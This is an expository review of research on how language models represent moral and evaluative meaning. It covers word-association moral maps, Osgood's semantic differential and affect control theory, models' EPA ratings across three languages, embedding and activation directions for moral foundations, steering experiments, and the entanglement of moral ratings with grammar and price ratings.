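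The finding about concreteness is much stronger. The researchers used a list of about 37,000 words that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and counted a word as concrete if it scored above 3.5. Llama gave fewer concrete responses than people for every foundation, and only half as many for fairness and loyalty. Its average score was also lower for every foundation, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. For example, people answered "vomit" with "green" and "smell", while Llama's responses included "queasy" and "poisoning".

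The high temperature is unlikely to be the cause. Rodriguez and colleagues ran Llama at four temperatures from 0.3 to 2 and found that temperature had no significant effect on how concrete its responses were.

It is less clear that the difference has anything to do with morality. Rodriguez and colleagues used general vocabulary and divided the concreteness of each first response by that of its cue. The average ratio was 1.14 for people, 1.18 for Llama, 1.12 for Mistral and 1.05 for Qwen, and the type of respondent explained only 0.3% of the variation. But when they sorted the cues by concreteness, people's responses were relatively more concrete than the models' for abstract cues and relatively less concrete for concrete cues.

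Words such as "discrimination" and "betrayal" are abstract, so the gap that Xiang and colleagues found may reflect how Llama responds to abstract words in general. To show that morality plays a part, they would need to compare moral cues with equally abstract cues that have no moral content, such as "theory" or "duration". Their data contain plenty of such cues.

The result may also depend on the task. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) tested people and models on chains of associations, in which one association leads to the next. Both groups' words became more abstract along the chain, but the models' words were more concrete than people's overall. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Llama 3.1 8B gives fewer concrete responses than people do to the most negative moral words, but not the much broader claim that language models think in abstractions.

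Xiang and colleagues warn that a model with no experience or feelings behind its negative concepts might misjudge how serious a harm is. They did not test this, and a difference of a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale is weak evidence for it.

### One small model from 2024

All these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. Xiang and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say other researchers can apply the method to any language model. More than a year after they presented it, no one appears to have published a moral map of a newer model. The study by Rodriguez and colleagues comes closest to a replication, since it used the same Llama model and two others. But it covered 490 general cues and did not calculate moral scores.

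That study also suggests that the method may not transfer to other models as easily as its developers expect. Raising the temperature made Llama's responses much more varied but barely changed Qwen's. At a temperature of 2, Qwen's first responses to all the cues included 1,020 distinct words, compared with 9,175 for people. A network built from so few distinct words would have few links along which moral scores could spread, so any difference from people's map might reflect the missing links rather than the model's moral concepts.

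One could address this by weighting the links by the model's word probabilities instead of its sampled responses. Another option is to remove links from people's network until it has as many as the model's, then recalculate both sets of scores. This second method is also worth trying on the existing data, because people's network has almost twice as many links as Llama's. If "prejudice" and "discrimination" then rose towards the top of people's negative list, the most quoted difference between the two maps would be partly due to people's network having more links.

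## The semantic differential, and models asked to fill it in

Xiang and colleagues built their moral map of Llama by inferring how good or bad a word was from the words associated with it. With a semantic differential, researchers ask directly how good or bad the word is. *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957) presents the semantic differential as a general technique rather than a fixed test, so researchers can choose words and scales that suit their subject.

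### From pairs of adjectives to three dimensions

In a typical session, a participant sees a word such as "thief" above a set of scales. Each scale runs between two opposite adjectives, such as kind and cruel, clean and dirty, or strong and weak, and usually has seven positions. The participant marks one position on every scale. The researcher turns the marks into numbers and averages them over all participants, which gives the word one score per scale.

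Many of these scores are nearly redundant. Words that people rate as kind also tend to get high ratings for being clean, pleasant and honest. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind such correlations. With three dimensions, it treats the score of word *w* on scale *s* as

*x<sub>ws</sub>* = *a<sub>s</sub>E<sub>w</sub>* + *b<sub>s</sub>P<sub>w</sub>* + *c<sub>s</sub>A<sub>w</sub>* + *e<sub>ws</sub>*

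*E<sub>w</sub>*, *P<sub>w</sub>* and *A<sub>w</sub>* are the word's positions on the three dimensions. The loadings *a<sub>s</sub>*, *b<sub>s</sub>* and *c<sub>s</sub>* measure how much the scale depends on each dimension, and *e<sub>ws</sub>* is the part of the score that the dimensions don't explain. If the scale from cruel to kind had loadings of 0.8, −0.2 and 0, a word at 2 on the first dimension and 1 on the second would have a predicted score of 1.4.

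Factor analysis produces only numbers, so researchers name each dimension by looking at which scales load highest on it. Osgood and his colleagues named them evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Together these typically account for about half of the variation in ratings, so reducing a word to three numbers discards a lot of information. Heise (2014), in *Cultural variations in sentiments*, reports that the same three dimensions appeared in all 30 cultures of a later project that Osgood directed.

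Researchers who want only these EPA ratings now usually give participants one scale per dimension, with several adjectives at each end. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) describes a version in which the evaluation scale runs from "bad, awful" to "good, nice". By convention, scores range from −4.3 to 4.3, where 0 is neutral and 1 means roughly "slightly". At least 25 people normally rate each word.

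### A thief, a judge and a martyr

The ratings below come from a survey in Indiana between 2002 and 2004. *Equations and Concepts Averaged Across Sexes* lists the survey's ratings in full. The survey did not include "thief" or "martyr", so the table gives the nearest words it did include.

| Word | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge | 1.00 | 2.23 | −0.28 |
| patient | 0.98 | −0.73 | −0.97 |
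| robber | −2.91 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| pickpocket | −2.94 | −0.56 | 0.13 |
| saint | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.14 |
| victim | −1.97 | −2.41 | −1.90 |
| executioner | −2.18 | 2.15 | −0.81 |

A scale from good to bad alone would not distinguish a judge from a patient, or a victim from an executioner. Their potency ratings differ by about three points in one pair and four and a half in the other. People rate the robber and the pickpocket as equally bad, but see the robber, who uses force or threats, as somewhat stronger. A thief would probably score close to these two.

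A martyr's position is harder to guess, since martyrs resemble both saints and victims. *Villains, Victims, and Heroes in Character Theory and Affect Control Theory* (Bergstrand and Jasper, 2018) places martyrs with the heroes but notes that they start out among the victims. This change from weak to strong is central to the idea of a martyr, and a single average rating cannot record it.

### Evaluation and moral goodness

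Evaluation covers much more than moral approval. Most people would presumably rate "sunshine" as good, although sunshine has no moral merit. In the Indiana survey, an infant (2.45) and a winner (2.46) score almost as high as a pastor (2.54), and a genius (2.03) scores higher than a minister (1.77). The scale's adjectives make this likely, because "nice" and "awful" apply to weather as easily as to character.

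The mixture of pleasantness and moral goodness also results from the factor analysis, which merges scales that rise and fall together across the words in the study. Kind things are mostly pleasant too, so the two kinds of scale merge. If a researcher chose words that differ in pleasantness and moral goodness, such as "dentist", "temptation" and "confession", the two might emerge as separate dimensions.

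Some people who have done nothing wrong get low ratings. The Indiana participants gave "battered woman" a score of −2.02, almost the same as "thug" (−2.00). "Unemployed person" (−1.49) and "sick person" (−1.02) also scored well below zero. The participants may have been rating how bad it is to be in these situations. Bergstrand and Jasper suggest a less charitable explanation, that pity for weak people can turn into contempt. In American ratings from 2015, they found that only 5 of the 50 least powerful identities had a positive evaluation, and three of those were "baby", "infant" and "toddler". The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

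The Indiana score for "victim" is unusually low. Scores in other American surveys range from −1.16 in Texas in 1998 to about −0.1 in North Carolina in 1978, and the 2015 scores are between −0.16 and −0.30. But all of these scores are negative, which would be strange if people were judging the moral character of victims.

Acts can also be unpleasant but right. "Accuse" has an evaluation of −1.58 and "admonish" −0.45, yet someone who witnesses a murder may have a duty to accuse the murderer. An auditor who treated evaluation as moral goodness would wrongly count accusing people as a vice. Similarly, a model's rating of −2 for "battered woman" does not necessarily express condemnation, and a positive rating may be about her worth as a person. A separate scale from immoral to moral would make the answers easier to interpret.

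### Affect control theory

Sociologists have used EPA ratings since the 1970s to predict how people react to events. David Heise's affect control theory starts from the ratings people in a culture normally give to identities such as "mother" and behaviours such as "abandon". An event can temporarily change these impressions. For example, a professor who yells at a student seems less nice than professors usually do. According to the theory, people find such discrepancies uncomfortable and act to reduce them. The professor might apologise, or observers might decide that this person is really a bully.

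The size of the discrepancy is called deflection. If *f<sub>i</sub>* is a usual rating and *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the corresponding impression after the event, then

*D* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *τ<sub>i</sub>*)²

The sum has nine terms, because the actor, the behaviour and the person acted on each have three ratings. Researchers usually set all the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* to 1. They predict the impressions with equations estimated from studies in which people rated the same words again after reading about an event. The table uses American equations from 1978 and the Indiana ratings for the event "the mother abandons the infant".

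| | Usual rating (E, P, A) | Impression after the event | Contribution to deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 2.80, 2.47, 1.30 | −1.66, 1.14, 1.18 | 21.7 |
| abandon | −2.67, −0.70, −0.83 | −2.60, 0.33, 0.10 | 1.9 |
| infant | 2.45, −1.60, 0.99 | 0.82, −2.46, 0.57 | 3.6 |

The total is 27.2. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the mother's evaluation, which drops by about 4.5 points. The infant's evaluation also falls, from 2.45 to 0.82, although the infant has done nothing. Bergstrand and Jasper describe events with values up to about 6 as normal, 7 to 14 as unusual, 15 to 22 as weird, and 23 or more as seemingly impossible. This event falls in the top range, so people should find it hard to believe that a mother would abandon an infant, or should stop seeing her as a typical mother.

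The equations solve part of the problem with unpleasant duties by multiplying some of the ratings together. One term multiplies the evaluation of the behaviour by the evaluation of the person it affects, so a bad act lowers the actor's evaluation less when it is done to a bad person. When a judge accuses a murderer, the judge's evaluation falls from 1.00 to 0.50. When the judge accuses a child, it falls to −1.11, even though the rating of "accuse" is the same.

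Deflection does not measure wrongness, however. Bergstrand and Jasper calculated it for several events using the 2015 ratings.

| Event | Deflection |
|---|---|
| A villain harms a victim | 1.4 |
| A hero helps a victim | 4.9 |
| A villain helps a victim | 12.6 |
| A victim harms a villain | 18.9 |
| A victim harms a hero | 32.3 |
| A hero harms a victim | 38.8 |

A villain harming a victim is clearly wrong, but it has the lowest deflection because people expect it of villains. Helping the victim would be much better morally but more surprising. Deflection therefore indicates how far an event departs from people's expectations, and an audit would still need to ask whether people approve of the event.

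The theory also represents each word with only three numbers, which leads to some odd predictions. Bergstrand and Jasper used Interact, the program that applies the equations, to predict how a hero would treat a villain. It produced the sensible answers "sentence", "incarcerate" and "jail". But it also predicted that a hero would propose marriage to a sidekick and that a villain would "josh" a hero. The identities closest to "hero" were "best friend", "true love" and "brain", which have similar ratings but refer to very different things. *Friend or Foe* (2021), a review of research on how people decide who someone is, describes the theory as unreliable for predicting which labels people will choose.

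### Predicting EPA ratings before chatbots

*Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments* (Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson, 2022) estimates that a survey of this kind covering 5,000 words would take more than 125,000 individual ratings and 400 hours of participants' time. Researchers therefore tried to predict the ratings from word embeddings. Early attempts worked well for evaluation but less well for potency and activity.

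One likely reason is that older embedding models stored a single list of numbers for each word, however people used it. "Judge" has quite different ratings as an identity and as a behaviour. People rate a baby as pleasant and active, but babying someone as unpleasant and passive. Across words that can be both, Mostafavi and colleagues found that the identity and behaviour ratings correlated at 0.73 for evaluation, 0.55 for potency and 0.40 for activity.

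Their solution was to train BERT on sentences such as "Happy employee greets bossy employer", so that it could use the context to predict ratings for all five words. For "jeweler" as the actor, it predicted 1.33, 1.00 and 0.04, compared with people's averages of 0.79, 0.49 and −0.63. (The collection actdata's *EPA dictionary data* includes the system's estimates alongside 39 sets of ratings from people. Anyone comparing a new model with "human" data from this source should leave them out.)

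Mostafavi and colleagues also compared the human ratings they used, which date from 2012 to 2014, with older surveys from North Carolina, Texas and Indiana. The table gives the lowest and highest of the three correlations in each case.

| | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Behaviours | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.32 to 0.70 |
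| Modifiers | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |

These figures are a useful standard for judging models. A correlation of 0.70 for the activity of behaviours would match the best agreement between two surveys of Americans, but 0.70 for evaluation would be poor. Some of the disagreement between surveys may reflect real changes in attitudes, since the oldest dates from 1978.

### General-purpose models in three languages

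Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025), in *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1, which are general-purpose models from 2024. The models estimated how people in the United States, France and Germany rate identities, behaviours, modifiers and settings in their own languages. Modifiers are mostly adjectives, such as "bossy", and settings are places or situations, such as an alley or a religious service. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's.

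They also tended to be too extreme, which a correlation cannot show. Suppose people rate three words at −2, 0.5 and 2, and a model rates them at −3, 0.75 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but every rating is 1.5 times as large as it should be. An auditor could easily mistake this for moral severity. If a model gave "traitor" a score of −3.5, compared with −2.58 in the Indiana survey, it might associate treason with more wickedness than people do, or it might just use the ends of the scale more freely, a response style that can affect any rating scale. It would help to check whether the model also exaggerates its ratings of morally neutral words such as "winner".

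Exaggerated ratings would also distort predictions from affect control theory, because deflection squares the differences between usual ratings and impressions. If both were 25% further from zero for a model than for people, every deflection would be about 56% higher. An event with a deflection of 15, at the bottom of the "weird" range, would rise to about 23, which counts as seemingly impossible.

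Combs and colleagues also found that the correlations between the three dimensions in the models' ratings only loosely resembled those in people's. In the 2015 American ratings, good identities tend to be strong ones, with a correlation of 0.48 between evaluation and potency. Important exceptions include murderers, who are rated bad but strong, and infants, who are rated good but weak. A model that linked goodness and strength too closely would get these exceptions wrong, even if its ratings on each dimension correlated well with people's overall. If it treated the two as unrelated, it would miss people's tendency to rate powerless groups as bad.

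The models generally did better on English words than on French or German ones, although this varied with the dimension and the type of word. Combs and colleagues relate the pattern to earlier evidence that language models favour English and American views. Favouring English and favouring American views are separate problems. A model could misjudge how French people rate *juge* because it learned from less French text, or because it applies American attitudes to a French word. In the second case, its ratings of French words should be closer to Americans' ratings than to French people's. More French training text might fix the first problem but not the second, since that text could itself be translated from English.

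### Which ratings the models match

Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, covered a wider range of ratings. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 to rate 695 English words that children learn early, on 21 features. They adapted the instructions that human raters had received and told each model that it was a native English speaker. Each prompt listed all the words in a new random order, and they averaged the results of 10 runs.

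All four models matched people well on concreteness, on how easily a word calls up a mental image, and on how easily the body can interact with the thing it names, with rank correlations above 0.82. Agreement was much weaker for arousal, with correlations below 0.45. When the researchers grouped the features using several measures of similarity, valence, the feature closest to evaluation, tended to fall in a group with fairly good agreement, and arousal and dominance (how much in control a word makes someone feel) in the group with the poorest.

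Dominance and arousal sound like potency and activity, but they concern the rater's feelings rather than the thing being rated. On a potency scale, people rate how strong a murderer is, whereas on a dominance scale they rate how strong the word "murderer" makes them feel. Many people would presumably give a high rating on the first and a low rating on the second. The poor results for dominance and arousal therefore don't show that models would do badly on potency and activity. A rater's feelings may also be harder for a model to predict than a thing's properties, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because valence ratings are also about feelings.

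Another study found much better agreement on arousal. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had five models rate words and pictures, with 20 runs per model. For words from a standard list of emotional ratings, GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.79 for arousal and 0.90 for valence. The correlations for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust were between 0.89 and 0.93. Arousal still had the weakest agreement across the sets of words and pictures.

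The choice of words may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Toddlers' vocabularies contain many mild words, such as the names of foods and animals, and words are hard to rank by excitement when few of them are exciting. The emotional word list covers a wider range of excitement. Putting 695 words into a single prompt may also have lowered the quality of the ratings.

Neither study directly tests moral vocabulary. Early-learned words include few terms like "betrayal" or "justice". Ogg and colleagues dropped any item that triggered a model's content filter. This was probably unavoidable, but filters tend to block violent and sexual content, so the items most relevant to moral judgement may have been the most likely to be dropped.

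In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words and found that the models matched people better on features unrelated to the senses and movement. This fits the models' poor results in Hagihara and Miyazawa's study on features such as how strongly a word involves the mouth or torso, but not their good results on bodily interaction. Among moral concepts, this weakness is most likely to matter for disgust and physical suffering. But GPT-4o's disgust ratings agreed very well with people's in Ogg and colleagues' study, so a model may learn how disgusting people find a thing without learning much about its smell or feel.

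Good agreement on average can also hide errors that affect a study's conclusions. Hagihara and Miyazawa checked how ratings of each feature correlated with the age at which children learn a word. People's arousal ratings were almost uncorrelated with age (−0.03), but the correlation was −0.25 for GPT-4o's ratings and 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini's. Researchers using the two models would have reached opposite conclusions, neither of which matched the human data. Giving the models between 10% and 50% of the human ratings as examples brought no clear improvement.

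Both teams found less variation between repeated runs of a model than between people, which is a particular drawback for contested moral concepts. In the Indiana survey, the average evaluation was −0.18 for "feminist" and 0.17 for "police officer". Most participants may have been indifferent, or positive and negative ratings may have cancelled out. Many newer surveys include individual ratings or standard deviations, which show researchers which words divide people. Twenty nearly identical answers from a model would not show whether it had learned that people disagree. Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest varying the role the model plays, or asking it for a distribution of ratings instead of one number. An auditor could then compare the model's predicted disagreement about "feminist" with the actual disagreement among people.

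## Moral and evaluative directions inside the network

When a model rates words, its answers depend on the prompt and on how often it uses the ends of the scale. With an open model, researchers can compute something close to a semantic differential without prompting it. They take opposites such as "kind" and "cruel", find the line from one embedding to the other, and measure where other words fall along it.

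### From antonym pairs to a direction

One pair of antonyms gives only a rough line, because the two words differ in other ways too. "Kind" also means "type", for instance, while "cruel" has no such second meaning. Researchers therefore average several pairs with similar meanings. If *a<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* are the embeddings of the positive and negative words in pair *j*, and there are *N* pairs, the direction is

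*d* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> (*a<sub>j</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*) / ‖*a<sub>j</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*‖

The double bars stand for length, so every pair counts equally however far apart its two words are. The score of a word with embedding *w* is the cosine of the angle between *w* and the direction:

score(*w*) = (*w* · *d*) / (‖*w*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If "kind" is at (3, 2) and "cruel" is at (−1, −1), their difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). If "gentle" is at (2, 1) and "brutal" is at (−2, 1), their difference is (4, 0), which scales to (1, 0). The average of the two scaled differences is (0.9, 0.3), and a word's score is the cosine between its embedding and this average. "Nurse" at (1, 2) scores 0.71, "thief" at (−2, 1) scores −0.71, and "table" at (−1, 3) scores 0. In a real model, each embedding has thousands of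 numbers and most cosines are much closer to zero, and researchers look at how words rank rather than at the size of a single score.

### Embeddings compared with Americans' ratings

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared such scores with a survey of 1,750 people who roughly represented the US population. The survey covered 360 words and 40 scales, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. The researchers used ten antonym pairs per scale. Their main results come from three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open 2025 model family. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

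The researchers had to drop 59 words that take more than one token, and 12 scales, which left 301 words and 28 scales. The dropped scales included liberal to conservative, because people's ratings varied too much, and deserving to undeserving, because the researchers could not find enough antonym pairs. Both scales would be useful in a moral audit. The method works best for qualities that have many short, common opposites, which several moral ideas lack.

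Across the 28 scales, the correlations between the models' scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Kozlowski and colleagues call these values high given how noisy the ratings are and how different the two procedures are, but the scores account for only about 9% to 49% of the variation in people's ratings. Asking a model directly for ratings works better. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), the best of several recent models reached an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, where the estimated ceiling for people was about 0.89. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different words and scales. Some gap is expected, though, since embeddings leave out everything the model's layers add.

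The embeddings matched people much better on how the scales relate to one another than on the scores of individual words. The researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of scales, once from the survey and once from Gemma 3 12B's scores. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82 for the survey's words and 0.73 for the model's entire vocabulary. One reason may be that errors in individual word scores partly cancel out over hundreds of words. An auditor can therefore put more trust in a finding that a model's embeddings link kindness with beauty than in the exact position of "immigrant" on the scale from kind to cruel.

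### Three components, but not quite the usual three

Kozlowski and colleagues also looked for a few dimensions underlying the models' scores, as Osgood's team had done with people's ratings. They used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three components accounted for between 40% and 55% of the variance. If the 28 scales were unrelated, three components would account for about 11%.

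The first component was evaluation in both the survey and all three Gemma models. In the survey, it ran from "fraud" and "thief" to "graceful" and "peace". The third component was roughly activity, and in the models it ran from "rapid" and "danger" to "calm" and "slow".

The second component differed. In the survey, it ran from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", which the researchers interpret as potency. In the Gemma models, it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy", "fiery" and "charming", and was most closely tied to the scales blank–colorful and bland–savory, so the researchers call it vibrancy. The difference could matter for moral concepts, because potency separates a victim from an executioner in people's ratings. The embeddings may still contain information about strength, since principal components depend on which scales the researchers include, and a direction from weak to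 strong can exist without being one of the three along which words vary most.

### What happens when a word moves

Two directions that are not at right angles have a practical consequence. If the cosine between them is 0.3, moving a word a certain distance along one also moves it 0.3 times as far along the other. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the models' answers shift accordingly. They asked questions such as whether the model associates "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and computed

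*p*(kind) / (*p*(kind) + *p*(cruel))

from the probabilities of the two words. They averaged this over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the options. Then they pushed the embedding of "winter" along another direction, such as the one from ugly to beautiful, by 35% of the embedding's length, restored the original length and asked again.

Shifting "winter" along the model's beauty direction also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across all pairs of directions, these off-target effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. The most closely aligned pairs produced average shifts of about 10 percentage points in the smallest model, and smaller but still clear shifts in the two larger ones. Editing a model to associate a group with honesty will therefore probably change its other favourable associations with that group, and the cosines can be used to estimate which will change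 most.

Whitening can avoid this by transforming the space so that the directions overlap less. When Kozlowski and colleagues tried it, the average correlation with people's ratings fell by about 20%, so part of the overlap carries information about how people use these words.

### The "moral direction" in BERT

None of the 28 scales was chosen specifically to represent morality. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, had already looked for a single direction from wrong to right in BERT. Because right and wrong actions do not come in neat pairs of antonyms, they chose positive, neutral and negative verbs, such as "love", "help", "lie" and "steal", and put them into questions like "Should I lie?" They turned each question into a list of numbers and took the first principal component of these lists as the moral direction.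 They could then score any phrase by its position along this direction, with "killing people" set to −1.

For comparison, 29 students and 234 online participants answered the same kind of question with yes or no. Human scores range from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes).

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
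| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The method's scores had a correlation with people's answers of 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online participants. The method correctly handled "killing time", which a word list would probably get wrong. It did poorly on eating meat, and it ranked helping old people well below greeting a friend.

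The direction depended heavily on the choice of verbs. The verbs in the main test came from lists that earlier research had found to be strongly positive or negative, and the direction captured 25.64% of their variance, which the paper wrongly calls a majority. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the procedure with random verbs, the first component captured about 15%, and its correlation with people's answers was moderate at best. The result shows that BERT's representations separate approved from disapproved actions when researchers supply clear examples of both, but not that morality is the main way BERT organises actions.

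The direction is also probably not specifically moral. Nearly everyone agreed that one should have savings, which is prudent but hardly a moral duty. People can answer a "should" question with practical or moral advice, so both the human scores and the direction mix moral approval with general desirability. This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as filtering toxic text. When the researchers used the score to filter the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the share of prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.8% to 1.2%.

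### Separate directions for the five foundations

Yu and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each of five moral foundations, instead of a single moral direction, in the activations of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions). They started with published scenes of moral violations and used GPT-5 mini to write more, which people checked, for a total of a little over 200 per foundation. For all five directions, they used the same contrast set, a similar number of scenes about breaches of ordinary social convention.

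To test the directions, the researchers projected Reddit posts onto them and compared the scores of posts about each moral foundation with those of non-moral posts. In the models without instruction tuning, the two groups were between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations apart, depending on the model and the foundation. The separation was largest for authority and smallest for loyalty. In the typical model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the layer with the largest separation in each case. The signal is weak but appears consistently in many models, although the researchers call the directions "highly separable".

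Because the signal is present before instruction tuning, the models must have learned it from ordinary text. Instruction tuning then strengthened the signal for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. Before tuning, moral posts wrongly scored lower than non-moral ones in 33% of Llama 3.1 8B's layers. After tuning, they did so in only 4%.

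The five directions were also less distinct from one another than the headline suggests. Loyalty and authority were very close in all 14 models, at most 0.27 standard deviations apart. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was far from the other four directions in 12. The models therefore did not reproduce the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. Yu and colleagues instead describe a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority, with care and sanctity each standing alone, possibly because training rewards compliance. The near overlap of loyalty and authority fits poorly with their conclusion that models separate morality into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions".

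### Smaller features, and tests by steering

Each of these directions is a mixture. Yu and colleagues separated the components with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of tens of thousands. They looked for the ten features most closely aligned with each direction at every fourth layer. The alignment peaked around the middle of the network in the Llama models but rose sharply near the end in Qwen3 30B. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the features that made up care included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress.

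GPT-5.1 described each feature based on texts that activated it, and experts corrected about 8% of the descriptions. Even after these corrections, some labels are hard to accept as moral. One "authority" feature responds to polite, expert-style answers to questions, and one "fairness" feature responds to the grading of evidence in scientific studies. A feature can point in roughly the same direction as a moral concept because the two often occur in similar texts.

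The steering experiments provide stronger evidence. The researchers added a direction to the activations, at up to 20% of their usual length, while the model answered a moral questionnaire with options from 1 to 5. They scored each answer as

Σ<sub>t</sub> *t* × *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the probability the model gives to option *t*. This registers shifts too small to change the model's most likely answer. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.41 before instruction tuning and 1.42 after. At the strongest setting, that is a shift of roughly 0.08 and 0.28 points on the five-point scale, at the layer where steering worked best. General knowledge scores fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. Steering with the ten sparse features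 usually had a larger effect than steering with the whole direction.

The team measured each direction's effect on the questions about its own foundation, but a direction that made a model agree with every moral statement would also pass this test. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran another experiment in which they removed each model's overall tendency to agree. They steered along the line from authority to care and recorded the answers to a different questionnaire, about general values such as tradition and benevolence. Answers moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases. However, steering towards care made only 4 of the 14 models describe themselves as more liberal. The main text's claim that steering recovers the link between binding values and conservatism is therefore supported by the answers about values but not by those to the political question.

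### The part that moral directions share

Even if the foundations have separate directions, those directions may have something in common. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six simple classifiers on the activations of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. Each classifier learned to distinguish sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences matched in length, structure and topic. The sixth foundation was liberty, a later addition to the theory. The weights of each classifier define a direction.

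The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and a part unique to it, the shared part accounts for about 26% of its squared length. Six non-moral classifiers, for qualities such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, had an average cosine of 0.013, so not every set of classifiers overlaps this much. The grouping of the foundations again did not match the individualizing and binding clusters, but this test could not have reached significance because there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three.

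Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and the common part could represent emotion, or plain goodness and badness, as easily as morality. Only one of the six comparison classifiers dealt with sentiment, so their low average is weak evidence about whether different kinds of emotional text would share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson identifies emotional but non-moral sentences as the missing control but did not test them. Yu and colleagues checked the emotional tone of their scenes with the program VADER and found no shared negative tone. But VADER scores tone mainly from individual words, and it gave the scenes of disloyalty a positive average of 0.21. The check shows that the wording of the scenes was not uniformly negative, even though the events they described were all bad in some way.

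### Moral, grammatical and economic value

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) examined whether models distinguish between different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences describing actions from very good to very bad, such as donating a kidney to a stranger or selling fake cancer medication. Each came in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, the versions instead mentioned an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which ranges from a cheap Casio to a Patek Philippe. Morality therefore varied independently of grammar in the first set and of price in the second.

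People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 over all 68 sentences. On a scale from −10 to 10, they gave the error-free sentence about the kidney an average of 8.9 for grammar and the one about fake medication 8.2. Qwen2.5 7B, however, gave −3.77 for grammar to an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages, even though that sentence contained an error.

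| | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
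| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Bad actions lowered the models' ratings for grammar and price, but grammatical errors and cheap objects did not lower their moral ratings, which agreed almost perfectly with people's. Large closed models hardly showed this effect, and neither did GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. Cho and colleagues found no relation between the effect and the number of parameters, and suspect that each developer's training methods matter more. They also showed that the effect was not simply due to models rating unusual sentences lower. When they matched sentences for predictability to the model, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammatical ratings was still 0.40.

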